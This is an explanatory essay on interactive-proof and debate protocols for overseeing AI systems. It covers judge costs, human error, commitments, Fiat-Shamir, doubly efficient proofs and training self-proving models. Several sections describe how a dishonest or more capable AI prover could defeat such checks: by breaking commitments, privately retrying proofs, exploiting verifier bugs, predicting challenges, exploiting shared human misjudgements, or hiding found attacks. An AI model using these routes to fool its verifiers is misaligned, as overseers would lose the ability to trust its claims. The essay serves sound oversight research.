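Suppose A claims that the lawyer would approve an odd number of a contract's 10,000 clauses. After each clause, A writes whether the number approved so far is odd or even. If the final entry is wrong, then at the first wrong entry A either misreported a verdict or updated the tally incorrectly. B points to that entry, and at most one question to the lawyer settles the debate. Flipping any single verdict changes the result, so no robust protocol could handle this claim, but debate can because B searches for the error.

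The protocol relativises because the lawyer gets only questions that the program would have asked. If the check has $T$ steps and each question is $q$ bits long, the honest prover does $O(T \log T)$ work, the verifier does $O(q \log T)$, and the number of questions to the lawyer doesn't grow with $T$. In another version, A describes the state of the computation halfway through instead of writing out the whole check. B says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A million steps take 20 halvings.

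People don't always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle as random, with some probability of a yes to each question. One of their examples is an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. A might say there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a certain study flawed. If B objects, the verifier puts the question to human raters, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4. If B doesn't object, the two provers generate a random number together, so that neither can steer the result, and use it to decide whether the study counts as flawed.

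This version also requires the check to be $K$-Lipschitz, because small changes in many probabilities can add up. This means that changing the probability of each answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$. Suppose a plan passes only if each of 100 questions gets a yes. If each gets a yes 99 per cent of the time, the plan passes 37 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, it passes only 13 per cent of the time, so $K$ is at least 23. People must answer $O(K^2)$ questions, so the protocol saves effort only if $K$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$.

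The notation leaves out a large constant. With the numbers in the published protocol and a natural logarithm, settling one disputed step when $K = 1$ takes about 20 million human answers. The honest side then wins with probability only 3/5, so reaching 99 per cent confidence would take about 135 repetitions and a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean with different constants, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce the number of human answers considerably. They prove that this number doesn't grow with the length of the check, but it could still be far too large for the protocol to be usable.

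In training, the two models would predict the person's answers from what they have already learned, and only the verifier's questions would go to real people. Once the models are in use, nobody would ask people, and the user would trust A's output unless B objected. The theorems also cover a plan that the AI devises itself, as long as it includes an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. They don't cover arguments with a flaw that the honest prover can't find.

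### How much of a debate the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate and its input the verifier has to read. Suppose the check is a circuit with $s$ logical gates. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names one that is wrong. Reading the gate's number takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and checking the gate takes three more, one for its output and two for its inputs. The total is

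$$\log_2 s + 3,$$

or 23 bits for a million gates.

They then apply the same method to the debate's own judge. In any debate of practical length, the judge is itself a circuit of reasonable size, so A can write out the judge's working and B can point to an error in it. The problems that debate can efficiently decide are therefore exactly those it can decide with a judge that reads only $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input. A verifier that reads $k$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach only about $2^k$ different places, so $k$ must be at least about $\log_2 n$. Letting the verifier toss coins saves at most about three bits.

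Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum. If the number of gates in the judge's circuit is the square of the input length, the formula gives 43 queries, which is still very few.

The count is a poor measure of human time, though. Nearly all of those bits are B's directions to the disputed place, such as "page 412, line 7". The last three bits are enough to settle the dispute if the gate is an "and", but if it stands for a lawyer's opinion, the lawyer has to read the clause and think about it, which may take an afternoon. The 2026 paper leaves open how questions to people would affect the total, and what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

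### When people are consistently wrong

All these theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Soundness means that the AI can't get a claim accepted if the full check, with the same person answering every question, would reject it. If the person is wrong, the protocol can work as designed and still accept a false claim.

Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. But if a shared misconception makes all five wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions, the majority is wrong on those questions too.

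A robust check tolerates some shared misconceptions too. If people are wrong about 2 per cent of the questions in a check that tolerates 5 per cent, the result is the same as if they had got everything right. However, the 5 per cent limit applies to the questions in this particular check, and the AI may influence what they are. Lawyers might misjudge only 2 per cent of the clauses they normally see, but an AI that has learned which kinds they misjudge can draft a contract where 1,000 of the 10,000 clauses are of those kinds. Spot checks won't reveal the problem, because they compare the AI's list with the lawyer's verdicts, and the two agree.

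Debate is more fragile, because one mistake by the human judge can decide it. Suppose A gives the correct verdict on all 10,000 clauses, and the lawyer would get 200 of them wrong. B can win by naming any one of those 200, because the lawyer will disagree with A about it. A can defend itself only by predicting the lawyer's wrong verdicts and giving those instead. The honest prover in the theorems does this, since its job is to report what the oracle would say. Training by debate could therefore favour something like the human simulator in the diamond vault, which reports what a person would conclude even when it has better information.

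Treating people's answers as random doesn't solve this. If 80 per cent of raters share a misconception about a study, a debater who puts the chance of that answer at 80 per cent is correct under the debate's rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that human judgement is fallible in many ways. They leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly, either a limited number of arbitrary questions or a random selection.

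The polynomial method does not tolerate errors in the data either. In the four-clause example, one wrong verdict on clause (0,1) changes the value at (3,5) by 4. If a register contains a mistake, so does its extension, and the proof will correctly confirm whatever follows from that mistake.

Overseers can reduce systematic error by changing the questions they ask readers. A reader who has never visited the town will probably say that "two doors down from the bakery on the square" is harmless, and so will five more readers from elsewhere. But the same reader could use a map to check whether the square has only one bakery and whether the user's house is two doors away from it. A check built from these questions would catch the leak. Someone has to write the program that breaks the judgement down into such questions, and all the theorems take that program as given.

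## How powerful the prover may be

An overseer with a good program for the check still needs to know how powerful a cheating prover the protocol can withstand. The three-colouring protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, while the hash-tree protocol for robust checks fails if the prover can break the hash function. The protocol must also be practical for an honest prover. Even a protocol that defeats every cheat is useless if following it honestly would take an AI system thousands of years.

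### Two kinds of sealed box

A protocol is called a proof if it is sound against every prover, and an argument if it is sound only against provers that can't break some cryptographic assumption. The three-colouring protocol can be either, depending on the commitment scheme.

The encryption that Goldreich and his co-authors use prevents even a prover with unlimited computing power from changing a committed colour, so the protocol is a proof. But a verifier that broke the encryption could read all the colours.

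A commitment scheme that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 has the opposite strengths. As in the example of Schnorr's protocol, take all powers modulo 23. The verifier picks a secret exponent, say 7, and publishes $2^7 = 13$. The prover numbers the colours 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue. To commit to colour $c$, it picks a random $r$ between 0 and 10 and sends

$$F = 2^r \cdot 13^c.$$

For red with $r = 3$, this is $8 \cdot 13 = 104$, which reduces to 12. To open the commitment, the prover sends $r$ and $c$, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

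Green with $r = 7$ also gives 12, and so does blue with $r = 0$. Every possible $F$ has one opening for each colour, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the colour from it. But a prover that knows the secret exponent $w$ can calculate all three openings and choose among them later. Conversely, anyone with two openings of the same commitment can calculate $w$. Here red and green give $3 + w = 7 + 2w$ modulo 11, so $w = 7$. Cheating is therefore as hard as finding the exponent. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently for suitable numbers with hundreds of digits, but a prover with unlimited computing power could, so three-colouring with this commitment is an argument.

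As Damgård and Nielsen explain in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (2008), no commitment scheme can be secure against a prover and a verifier who both have unlimited computing power. If a commitment to red could not also be opened as green, the verifier could try every opening and rule green out. A commitment that hides the colour from such a verifier must therefore have a second opening, and a prover with unlimited power can find it.

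Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan describe a similar limit for whole protocols in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function*. It is unlikely that every problem in NP has a protocol whose soundness and hiding both withstand unlimited computing power. They prefer to make the hiding unconditional and let soundness rest on a computational assumption. A cheating prover has to break that assumption during the conversation, with the computers of the day, but a curious verifier can keep the record and work on it for decades.

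That preference makes less sense in AI oversight, where the prover is the stronger party from the start. A proof seems the better choice if one is practical for the overseer, although the confidential data then stay hidden only as long as nobody breaks the encryption. If nothing needs hiding, the prover can send the colouring itself, and soundness needs no assumption.

### A prover that can change its mind

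Suppose the prover has found the secret exponent and wants to convince the verifier that the four-vertex graph with all six edges has a three-colouring. It sends four random powers of 2 as its commitments. When the verifier names an edge, the prover picks two different colours at random, then calculates and sends the matching openings, which the verifier accepts.

With binding commitments, a cheating prover could pass each round on this graph with probability at most 5/6, so 100 rounds would almost always catch it. Now it passes every round, however many there are. A later audit of the record would find nothing unusual either, because the commitments and openings have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest prover with a colourable graph.

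The stated error of an argument does not include the chance that its assumption is false. For a graph with 100 edges, 1,000 rounds give an error of about 0.00004. If the overseer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI can open commitments two ways, the real risk of accepting a false claim is about 1 per cent, even after 10,000 rounds.

### Why short proofs are usually arguments

Overseers would like proofs that are short and quick to check, and most practical systems that offer this are arguments. A hash tree can compress a list of a million yes-or-no answers into a 256-bit string. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such lists but only $2^{256}$ possible strings, so vast numbers of lists share the same string. The commitment is binding only because nobody can find two lists with the same string.

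If every colourable graph had a valid 40-bit proof and no other graph had one, anybody could decide whether a graph was colourable by trying all $2^{40}$ strings, about a trillion. Researchers don't expect such a shortcut to exist for large graphs. An argument can be short because it allows false claims to have valid-looking proofs, as long as those proofs are too hard to find. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* presents this weaker guarantee, called computational soundness, as a way round limits that apply to proofs. Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* describes short certificates of this kind for every computation.

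The assumption would be hard to prove. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, shows that if even one argument system is safe against cheating provers with feasible computing power but not against those with unlimited power, then some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory can't be solved efficiently. Most researchers believe such problems exist, but nobody has proved it.

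### Would the assumption hold against a superhuman AI?

An AI system can be far more intelligent than people and still run on ordinary computers. Trying $2^{128}$ keys at a rate of $10^{18}$ per second would take about 10 trillion years, no matter who wrote the program. But if the AI found a method that needed only $2^{64}$ steps, the same computer would finish in 18 seconds. So the security of an argument depends on whether the AI can find a better method, as well as on how much hardware it has.

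Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two well-studied targets. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme and candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model worked for about 60 hours, with roughly $100,000 in computing charges, and found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that speeds up an attack. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

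The other target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The model improved the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, which is far too many to be practical.

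Neither result threatens a system in use. HAWK isn't deployed, its larger keys remain impractical to attack, and the full AES is unaffected. The results also don't directly show how secure the commitments in a given proof system are. Anthropic found smaller improvements, of less than a factor of ten, in attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. Cryptographers designed Poseidon for zero-knowledge proofs, so that improvement is more relevant here, but a factor of ten is only about three bits of security.

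People break candidate schemes too. Anthropic notes that an earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The new part seems to be how much of the work an AI system did, and how quickly, on a scheme that specialists had examined. Cryptographers call a problem hard partly because capable people have tried to solve it and failed. Those failures are weaker evidence if the prover is better at finding attacks than those people were.

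Overseers would also be unwise to feel reassured if they asked an AI to look for an attack and it found none. In the early runs on AES, Anthropic's model reported nothing easy to find and suggested changing the target. It found the new attack only after its supervisor told it to keep looking for original ideas. That model reported its discoveries, but a dishonest prover with a way to open its commitments would have strong reason to hide it.

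Checking such discoveries can also be hard. The HAWK attack runs on a computer, so anyone can test whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Overseers can reduce the danger by using larger numbers than people currently think necessary, or by committing to every value under two unrelated schemes and rejecting if the openings disagree. With two schemes, the prover has to break both to change a committed value, though breaking either one may be enough to reveal the data. These measures add a margin of safety, but the protocol is still an argument rather than a proof. If the prover is an AI that does original research in cryptography, protocols with unconditional soundness seem worth using even if they are considerably less efficient.

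### Challenges that the prover can't predict

Even a proof that withstands a prover with unlimited computing power assumes that the prover can't reliably predict the verifier's choices. A prover that always knows which edge the verifier will name next can fake each round as the simulator does, however secure the commitments are.

The verifier must therefore keep its random choices secret until the commitments arrive. This takes some care if the AI runs on the same machines as the verifier, can read the verifier's stored random numbers, or has learned how the verifier generates them. People who pick edges by feel are also a poor source of randomness, because they favour some choices over others.

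Many practical systems need no messages from the verifier. In the method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, the prover applies a hash function to its commitments and uses the result as the challenge. For three-colouring, it would prepare the commitments for all 1,000 rounds, hash them together and use the hash to choose 1,000 edges. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check at any time.

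However, the prover can now retry failed proofs in private. Suppose a graph has 100 edges and the prover's colouring has one bad edge. In a live conversation, the prover survives 1,000 rounds about once in 23,000 attempts, and the first failure exposes it. With the Fiat–Shamir method, it can try about 23,000 sets of commitments and publish only the one that works. The proof would need about 8,800 rounds to raise the expected number of attempts to $2^{128}$.

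A more basic worry is that this method's security proof treats the hash function as completely random, whereas a real hash function is a public program. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that this difference can lead the method to accept false claims with a standard type of proof system. Earlier examples of such failures used protocols contrived for the purpose. The cryptographer Matthew Green concludes in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that idealised models of hash functions can make people confident in insecure schemes.

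The practical danger is probably small for now. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the result as exciting in theory but says that the situations it covers are still highly contrived and that it is unlikely to lead to real attacks. An overseer that is present during the conversation can avoid the problem by sending its own random challenges.

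The verifier's code must also be correct. If it doesn't check that each opened value is one of the three permitted colours, the prover can colour the four-vertex graph with four colours and pass every round. A known mistake in Fiat–Shamir systems is to leave the claim out of the data that the prover hashes, which may let the prover change the claim after seeing the challenge.

An AI could realistically exploit such mistakes. Before it found the weaknesses in HAWK and AES, Anthropic's model had found incorrect implementations of sound algorithms in several major cryptographic libraries. A verifier meant to withstand a capable AI should therefore be as small as possible, and preferably come with a formal proof that its code follows the protocol.

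### When honesty takes too long

A protocol can exist even when its honest prover would need an impractical amount of computation. In the protocol behind Shamir's theorem, the verifier's part is easy, but for a formula with 100 variables the honest prover's first message depends on the formula's value at all $2^{100}$ combinations of true and false. At $10^{18}$ evaluations per second, computing the message directly would take about 40,000 years.

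An AI may well know the total without calculating it, perhaps because it noticed a pattern in the formula or learned from experience what such formulas usually do. It would still fail the protocol, because it couldn't calculate the messages an honest prover has to send. The verifier would then reject a true claim from an honest system. Completeness doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees only that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and that prover may need more computing power than exists.

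Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum addressed this in 2008 with doubly efficient interactive proofs, in which the honest prover does a feasible amount of computation and the verifier does far less. Unlike arguments, these proofs are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. One version works for claims that something doesn't exist, which often have no short witness.

Suppose an AI has examined the transfers between 1,000 companies and claims that no five of them all traded with one another. There are about 8.25 trillion groups of five, too many for the overseer to check. Let $A(u, v)$ be 1 if companies $u$ and $v$ traded and 0 otherwise, with $A(u, u) = 0$. The claim is then

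$$\sum_{v_1, \dots, v_5} \ \prod_{i < j} A(v_i, v_j) = 0,$$

since the product is 1 only if all ten pairs in the group traded. The prover and verifier can check the sum in five rounds, with the same procedure that the verifier used to catch the false total for "$x$ and $y$". Each round fixes one of the five variables at a random number. In a field with about $10^{18}$ elements, a false claim survives with a probability of at most about two in 100 trillion.

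The honest prover still has to do a few quadrillion steps, which is demanding but feasible for a large computer. The verifier mainly reads the table of about 500,000 pairs and evaluates its polynomial extension at ten random points, without ever looking at a group of five.

### Checking a computation layer by layer

The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum covers a much wider range of computations. It treats a computation as a circuit in layers, with the result at the top and the input at the bottom. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Write $V_i(z)$ for the value of gate $z$ in layer $i$, counting down from the top. Let $\text{add}_i(z, a, b)$ be 1 if gate $z$ adds the values of gates $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise, and define $\text{mult}_i$ similarly for multiplication. Then

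$$V_i(z) = \sum_{a, b} \Big[\text{add}_i(z,a,b)\big(V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)\big) + \text{mult}_i(z,a,b)\,V_{i+1}(a)\,V_{i+1}(b)\Big].$$

Both parties extend these functions to polynomials, just as one can extend the lawyer's four verdicts, so that a value at one random point depends on the whole layer. The protocol then works down the circuit:

1. The prover states the result, and the verifier picks a random point of the top layer's polynomial.
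2. The sum above relates the value there to the values in the next layer. The parties check it one variable at a time, which leaves a claim about the next layer at two random points.
3. They combine these into a claim about a single point and repeat the process for that layer.
4. At the bottom, the verifier calculates the value from the input, which it already has, and compares.

If the stated result is wrong, then with high probability the claim about each lower layer is also wrong, and the last claim conflicts with the input. The prover needs only the gate values, which it has from doing the computation, and some extra arithmetic.

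How much work the verifier saves depends on the circuit's shape. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes about two billion additions and multiplications, but they fit into 11 layers: one for the products and ten for adding them in pairs. The verifier's work grows roughly with the size of the input plus the number of layers, so it avoids nearly all the work of the multiplication. A computation that applies a hash function a billion times in a row has at least a billion layers, so the verifier saves very little. The circuit also has to follow a regular pattern, or the verifier would have to spend its time reading the wiring diagram.

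A later protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum handles any feasible computation that uses little memory, including long sequential ones. But Goldreich points out that in any doubly efficient proof, the honest prover's work is feasible, so the whole computation is too, and the verifier could have done it alone with more time. These proofs therefore help an overseer who has less computing power than the AI, but they don't help with claims that the AI reached by insight, or through training on more data than anyone could read, unless the AI can also produce a witness. Neither the layered protocol nor Shamir's can include a lawyer's opinion as a step.

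### Knowing there is a mistake without knowing where

For checks that involve human judgement, debate between two AI systems can keep the honest side's work feasible, but the protocol described earlier requires one debater to write out every step of the check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about that work, explains why this may be impractical. An AI may reach a conclusion in 1,000 steps that each make sense to it, but if a person needs another 1,000 steps to follow each one, the full argument for a human reader has a million steps.

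Debater A can write far fewer steps by expanding only the part that B disputes. A writes its 1,000 steps, B points to one it thinks is wrong, and A writes out the 1,000 smaller steps behind that one. B then picks one of those, and a person judges it. A has written 2,000 steps instead of a million, and the reduction grows with more levels.

The method fails if B can't tell which step is wrong. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the standard example uses prime numbers. Testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. If 15 were prime, $2^{14}$ would leave a remainder of 1 on division by 15. It leaves 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. Similar tests work for numbers with hundreds of digits that nobody can factor.

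Suppose A claims that such a number is prime, although it's the product of two large secret primes. A divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters have run the test and know that the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither knows which range contains a factor. B has to guess, and A will usually win because at most two of the 1,000 claims are false. If B guesses right, A can divide that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and B has to guess again.

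In this case B could show the judge the test itself. On other questions B may have nothing similar to show, for example when both AI systems recognise from long experience with similar cases that a conclusion is wrong. Changing the rules so that B wins by asserting that there is an error somewhere wouldn't work either, because B could then defeat every correct argument the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

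One proposed remedy resembles the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs. B multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of A whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. B already knows the answer, so if A claims to know that the range is empty when it isn't, B has shown that A is bluffing about questions of this type.

This requires B to make up questions that look like the real ones but whose answers it knows, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a case where B can't. Suppose the question is whether some string, combined with a given one, hashes to a fixed target. Making up a solved example is then as hard as solving a real one. If the target can vary, B can pick the string first and use the resulting hash as the target. A commenter on the post also asked why A couldn't answer "I don't know" every time. The person who replied conceded that nobody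 had yet found a useful way to define which questions are similar enough for such answers to count against A.

### Putting a probability on each claim

In the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, B only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the mistake. A has to show that B's estimates are wrong.

1. A, the prover, answers the question. B, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer.
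2. A breaks its argument into smaller claims, and B gives a probability for each.
3. A picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. A gains or loses according to how far B was from the person's answer, and in which direction.

Suppose A's argument has ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. B says that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If A picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it's false. On average it gains

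$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

A also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". A can gain only by knowing more than B about where the error is, and an obfuscated argument works because nobody knows this.

B might try to cheat by giving one estimate for a claim and incompatible estimates for its parts. The protocol therefore compares these estimates in every round and rewards A if it correctly predicted the direction of any discrepancy. The stakes rise each round, so an honest A can recover early losses when the protocol finally checks B's estimates against a person's verdict.

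Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a programmer and a reviewer. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a complicated program may still have a good sense of where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests of those parts. If the programmer can't supply convincing evidence, the reviewer can keep the probabilities low without finding the bug.

However, B can also defeat some correct arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many claims at once. To prevent this, an honest A needs a stable argument, meaning that if the probability of every part changes by less than $\varepsilon$, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is 1/2 in the main theorem. An argument that needs all ten of its parts isn't stable, because if each part drops from certain to 99 per cent, the conclusion drops to about 90 per cent, a change almost ten times as large.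 If the conclusion needs only a majority of 11 independent parts, the same drop in each part leaves it practically certain.

The contract is again a hard case, because one bad clause ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest finding several independent pieces of evidence for each question and taking a majority vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty survey would look like strong support. Without voting, an unstable argument only makes the method less useful, since an honest B can still defeat a false claim. With voting, the method's safety depends on the evidence being independent, which someone has to establish by other means.

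The theorems are also further from practice than they may seem. They guarantee a B that needs "not too much" more computing than A, but the bound on B's size contains the factor $2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each step of the argument. This factor counts as a constant because $q$ doesn't grow with the input. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, which guarantees that A answers correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. If the full human-readable argument is as long as the square of the input, and the constants hidden in the notation equal 1, then $q$ is 12,800 and the factor is $2^{25{,}600}$. Perhaps a better analysis would reduce this factor, or trained models would need far less computing.

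The guarantee is also weaker than ordinary soundness because it doesn't bound the chance of error on each question. It concerns A's average reward over a range of questions, so that training should favour correct answers. The proof that a suitable B exists builds it step by step from the true answers. Nobody has those answers for the questions that need a debate, so users of the protocol have to hope that training finds such a B without them.

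## Training a model to act as the prover

Other protocols leave a similar gap, because a model that answers questions well may never have learned to send the messages an honest prover would send. Researchers have tried to close it by training models against a hand-written verifier, and by training the verifier as well.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a self-proving model as one that answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is ordinary code for one type of question, and its author has to prove by hand that it is complete and sound. Let $\delta$ be its soundness error, so that for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, it accepts with probability at most $\delta$. A model is self-proving with error $\varepsilon$ if

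$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[V \text{ accepts the model's answer to } x] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the questions come from.

This definition doesn't mention the right answers, but a model that satisfies it must give them most of the time. Let $c$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Gozon and Tian split the accepted answers into correct and incorrect ones:

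$$1 - \varepsilon \;\le\; \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \;\le\; c + \delta(1 - c) \;\le\; c + \delta.$$

Rearranging gives $c \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon$. If $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the model is correct at least 95 per cent of the time. (Keeping the factor $1 - c$ raises this slightly, to 95.96 per cent.)

Users who see only accepted answers do much better than that. Out of 10,000 questions, the verifier accepts at least about 9,600 answers. At most about 404 answers are wrong, and the verifier accepts about one in a hundred of those, so users see only about four wrong answers.

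That calculation needs both error rates. Soundness holds for every input, while $\varepsilon$ is an average over $\mu$. If 4 per cent of the questions are of some difficult type, the model can fail on all of them and still meet $\varepsilon = 0.04$. Someone who asks only questions of that type may then get no useful answers, but each wrong answer still has at most a 1 per cent chance of passing.

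Even when $\delta$ is 0.01, an accepted answer can be less than 99 per cent likely to be right. If the model gets 10,000 difficult questions wrong, the verifier may accept 100 of the answers, all of them wrong. Retrying also makes it more likely that the verifier will accept a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose verifier rejects an answer should ask the model again or find a better model, but a user who asks 100 times and gets a wrong answer each time has up to a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one accepted. The solution is to make $\delta$ much smaller. Running the protocol five times on each answer, with fresh randomness each time, reduces it from 0.01 to one in ten billion.

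The definition also extends to approximate answers. Amit and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some number below a billion, where a user might be content with any count within 1,000 of the truth. The verifier must then accept the exact count from an honest prover and reject any count that is off by more than 1,000, but it may accept or reject a count in between.

### Learning from accepted transcripts

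Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. *Transcript learning* works by imitation:

1. An honest prover, which must already exist as a program, answers sample questions and convinces the verifier each time.
2. The trainers record the conversations, including the answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies.
3. They train the model to predict the prover's part of each conversation, one token (a digit, sign or piece of a word) at a time.

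Let $\alpha_s$ be the probability that the model produces token $s$ of the recorded proof, given everything before it. It reproduces the whole proof with probability $p = \prod_s \alpha_s$, and training tries to raise the average of $p$ over all questions. The verifier accepts every recorded conversation, so this average can't exceed the model's true success rate, and raising it pushes up a lower bound on that rate. The size and direction of each update come from

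$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p = p \sum_s \nabla \log \alpha_s.$$

Each update makes every token of the recorded proof more likely, with the most weight on proofs that the model can already nearly reproduce.

The product in $p$ also shows why short proofs are easier to learn. A model that gets each token right 95 per cent of the time reproduces a 20-token proof 36 per cent of the time, but a 100-token proof only 0.6 per cent of the time. Under certain assumptions, Amit and colleagues prove that the training reaches an expected success rate of $1 - \varepsilon$ after

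$$N = 4\left(\frac{C B_1 B_2}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

sample conversations. Here $C$ is the largest number of tokens the prover sends, $B_1$ limits how sharply the model's log-probabilities change with its parameters, and $B_2$ limits the size of the parameters in some model that already succeeds. Doubling the length of the proofs therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. One of the assumptions is that the average of $p$ is a concave function of the parameters, like a single hill with no lower peaks to get stuck on. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this, so the theorem is only a rough guide to practice.

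The need for an honest prover is a bigger limitation for oversight, because an overseer who can already run one has less reason to ask an AI. Doubly efficient proofs help somewhat, since their honest prover is feasible to run, even if doing so is slow or expensive.

Another option is to start from the solution and build the problem around it. One method of exchanging secret keys requires a large prime $p$ and the factors of $p - 1$. Factoring $p - 1$ is generally hard, so it's much easier to pick the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 = 30$, and 31 is prime. Repeating this produces as many solved examples as the trainers want. But Amit and colleagues warn that a model may learn patterns in how the trainers constructed the examples, which wouldn't help with problems from elsewhere.

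### Learning from the verifier's verdict

*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no honest prover. The model answers a question and replies to the verifier, whose code the trainers run. If the verifier accepts, the trainers adjust the model to make that whole conversation more likely. If the verifier rejects, they discard it. Amit and colleagues prove that, on average, these updates point in the direction that most increases the success rate itself:

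$$\nabla \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Acc} \cdot \sum_s \nabla \log \alpha_s\Big],$$

where Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it doesn't.

Reinforcement learning seems the better fit for an AI that knows more than its overseers, since the overseers only have to write the verifier. The model can also discover proofs nobody has shown it. But it gets only one bit of feedback at the end of each conversation, and learns nothing until it succeeds by chance. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about a million conversations for each useful update. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest training on transcripts until the model reaches a modest success rate, then switching to reinforcement learning, though they have no theorem about how long the reinforcement learning stage takes.

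### Teaching a small model to prove its arithmetic

Amit and colleagues tried both methods on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Their verifier relies on a fact known as Bézout's identity. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 92 and 78 is 2, the prover sends the numbers $-11$ and $13$. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78, and that

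$$-11 \cdot 92 + 13 \cdot 78 = 2.$$

An answer that is too large fails because it doesn't divide both numbers. An answer of 1 is too small, and no coefficients could produce it, because every sum of multiples of 92 and 78 is a multiple of 2. No wrong answer can pass, so the soundness error is exactly 0.

The model was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 6.3 million parameters. The researchers trained it on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 pairs that weren't in the training data.

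| Training method | Correct answer | Answer with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on plain transcripts got almost every answer right but could prove only three in five. About 97 per cent of the answers the verifier rejected were therefore correct. An overseer who relied only on the verifier's verdict would discard many correct answers from such a model.

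The intermediate steps made the largest difference. The standard way to find the coefficients is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder: 92 and 78 leave 14, then 78 and 14 leave 8, and so on down to 2. In the last row of the table, the model learned to write out some of these steps before the proof, and a simple program removed them before the verifier received the proof. The model could also prove answers for pairs that need more steps than any of its training examples included, so it had learned more than how to carry out a fixed number of steps.

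Reinforcement learning was far slower, taking four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. It improved the success rate by a large margin, though the paper is inconsistent about the figures, giving the starting rate as either 40 or 48 per cent and the final rate as either 78.3 or 79.3 per cent.

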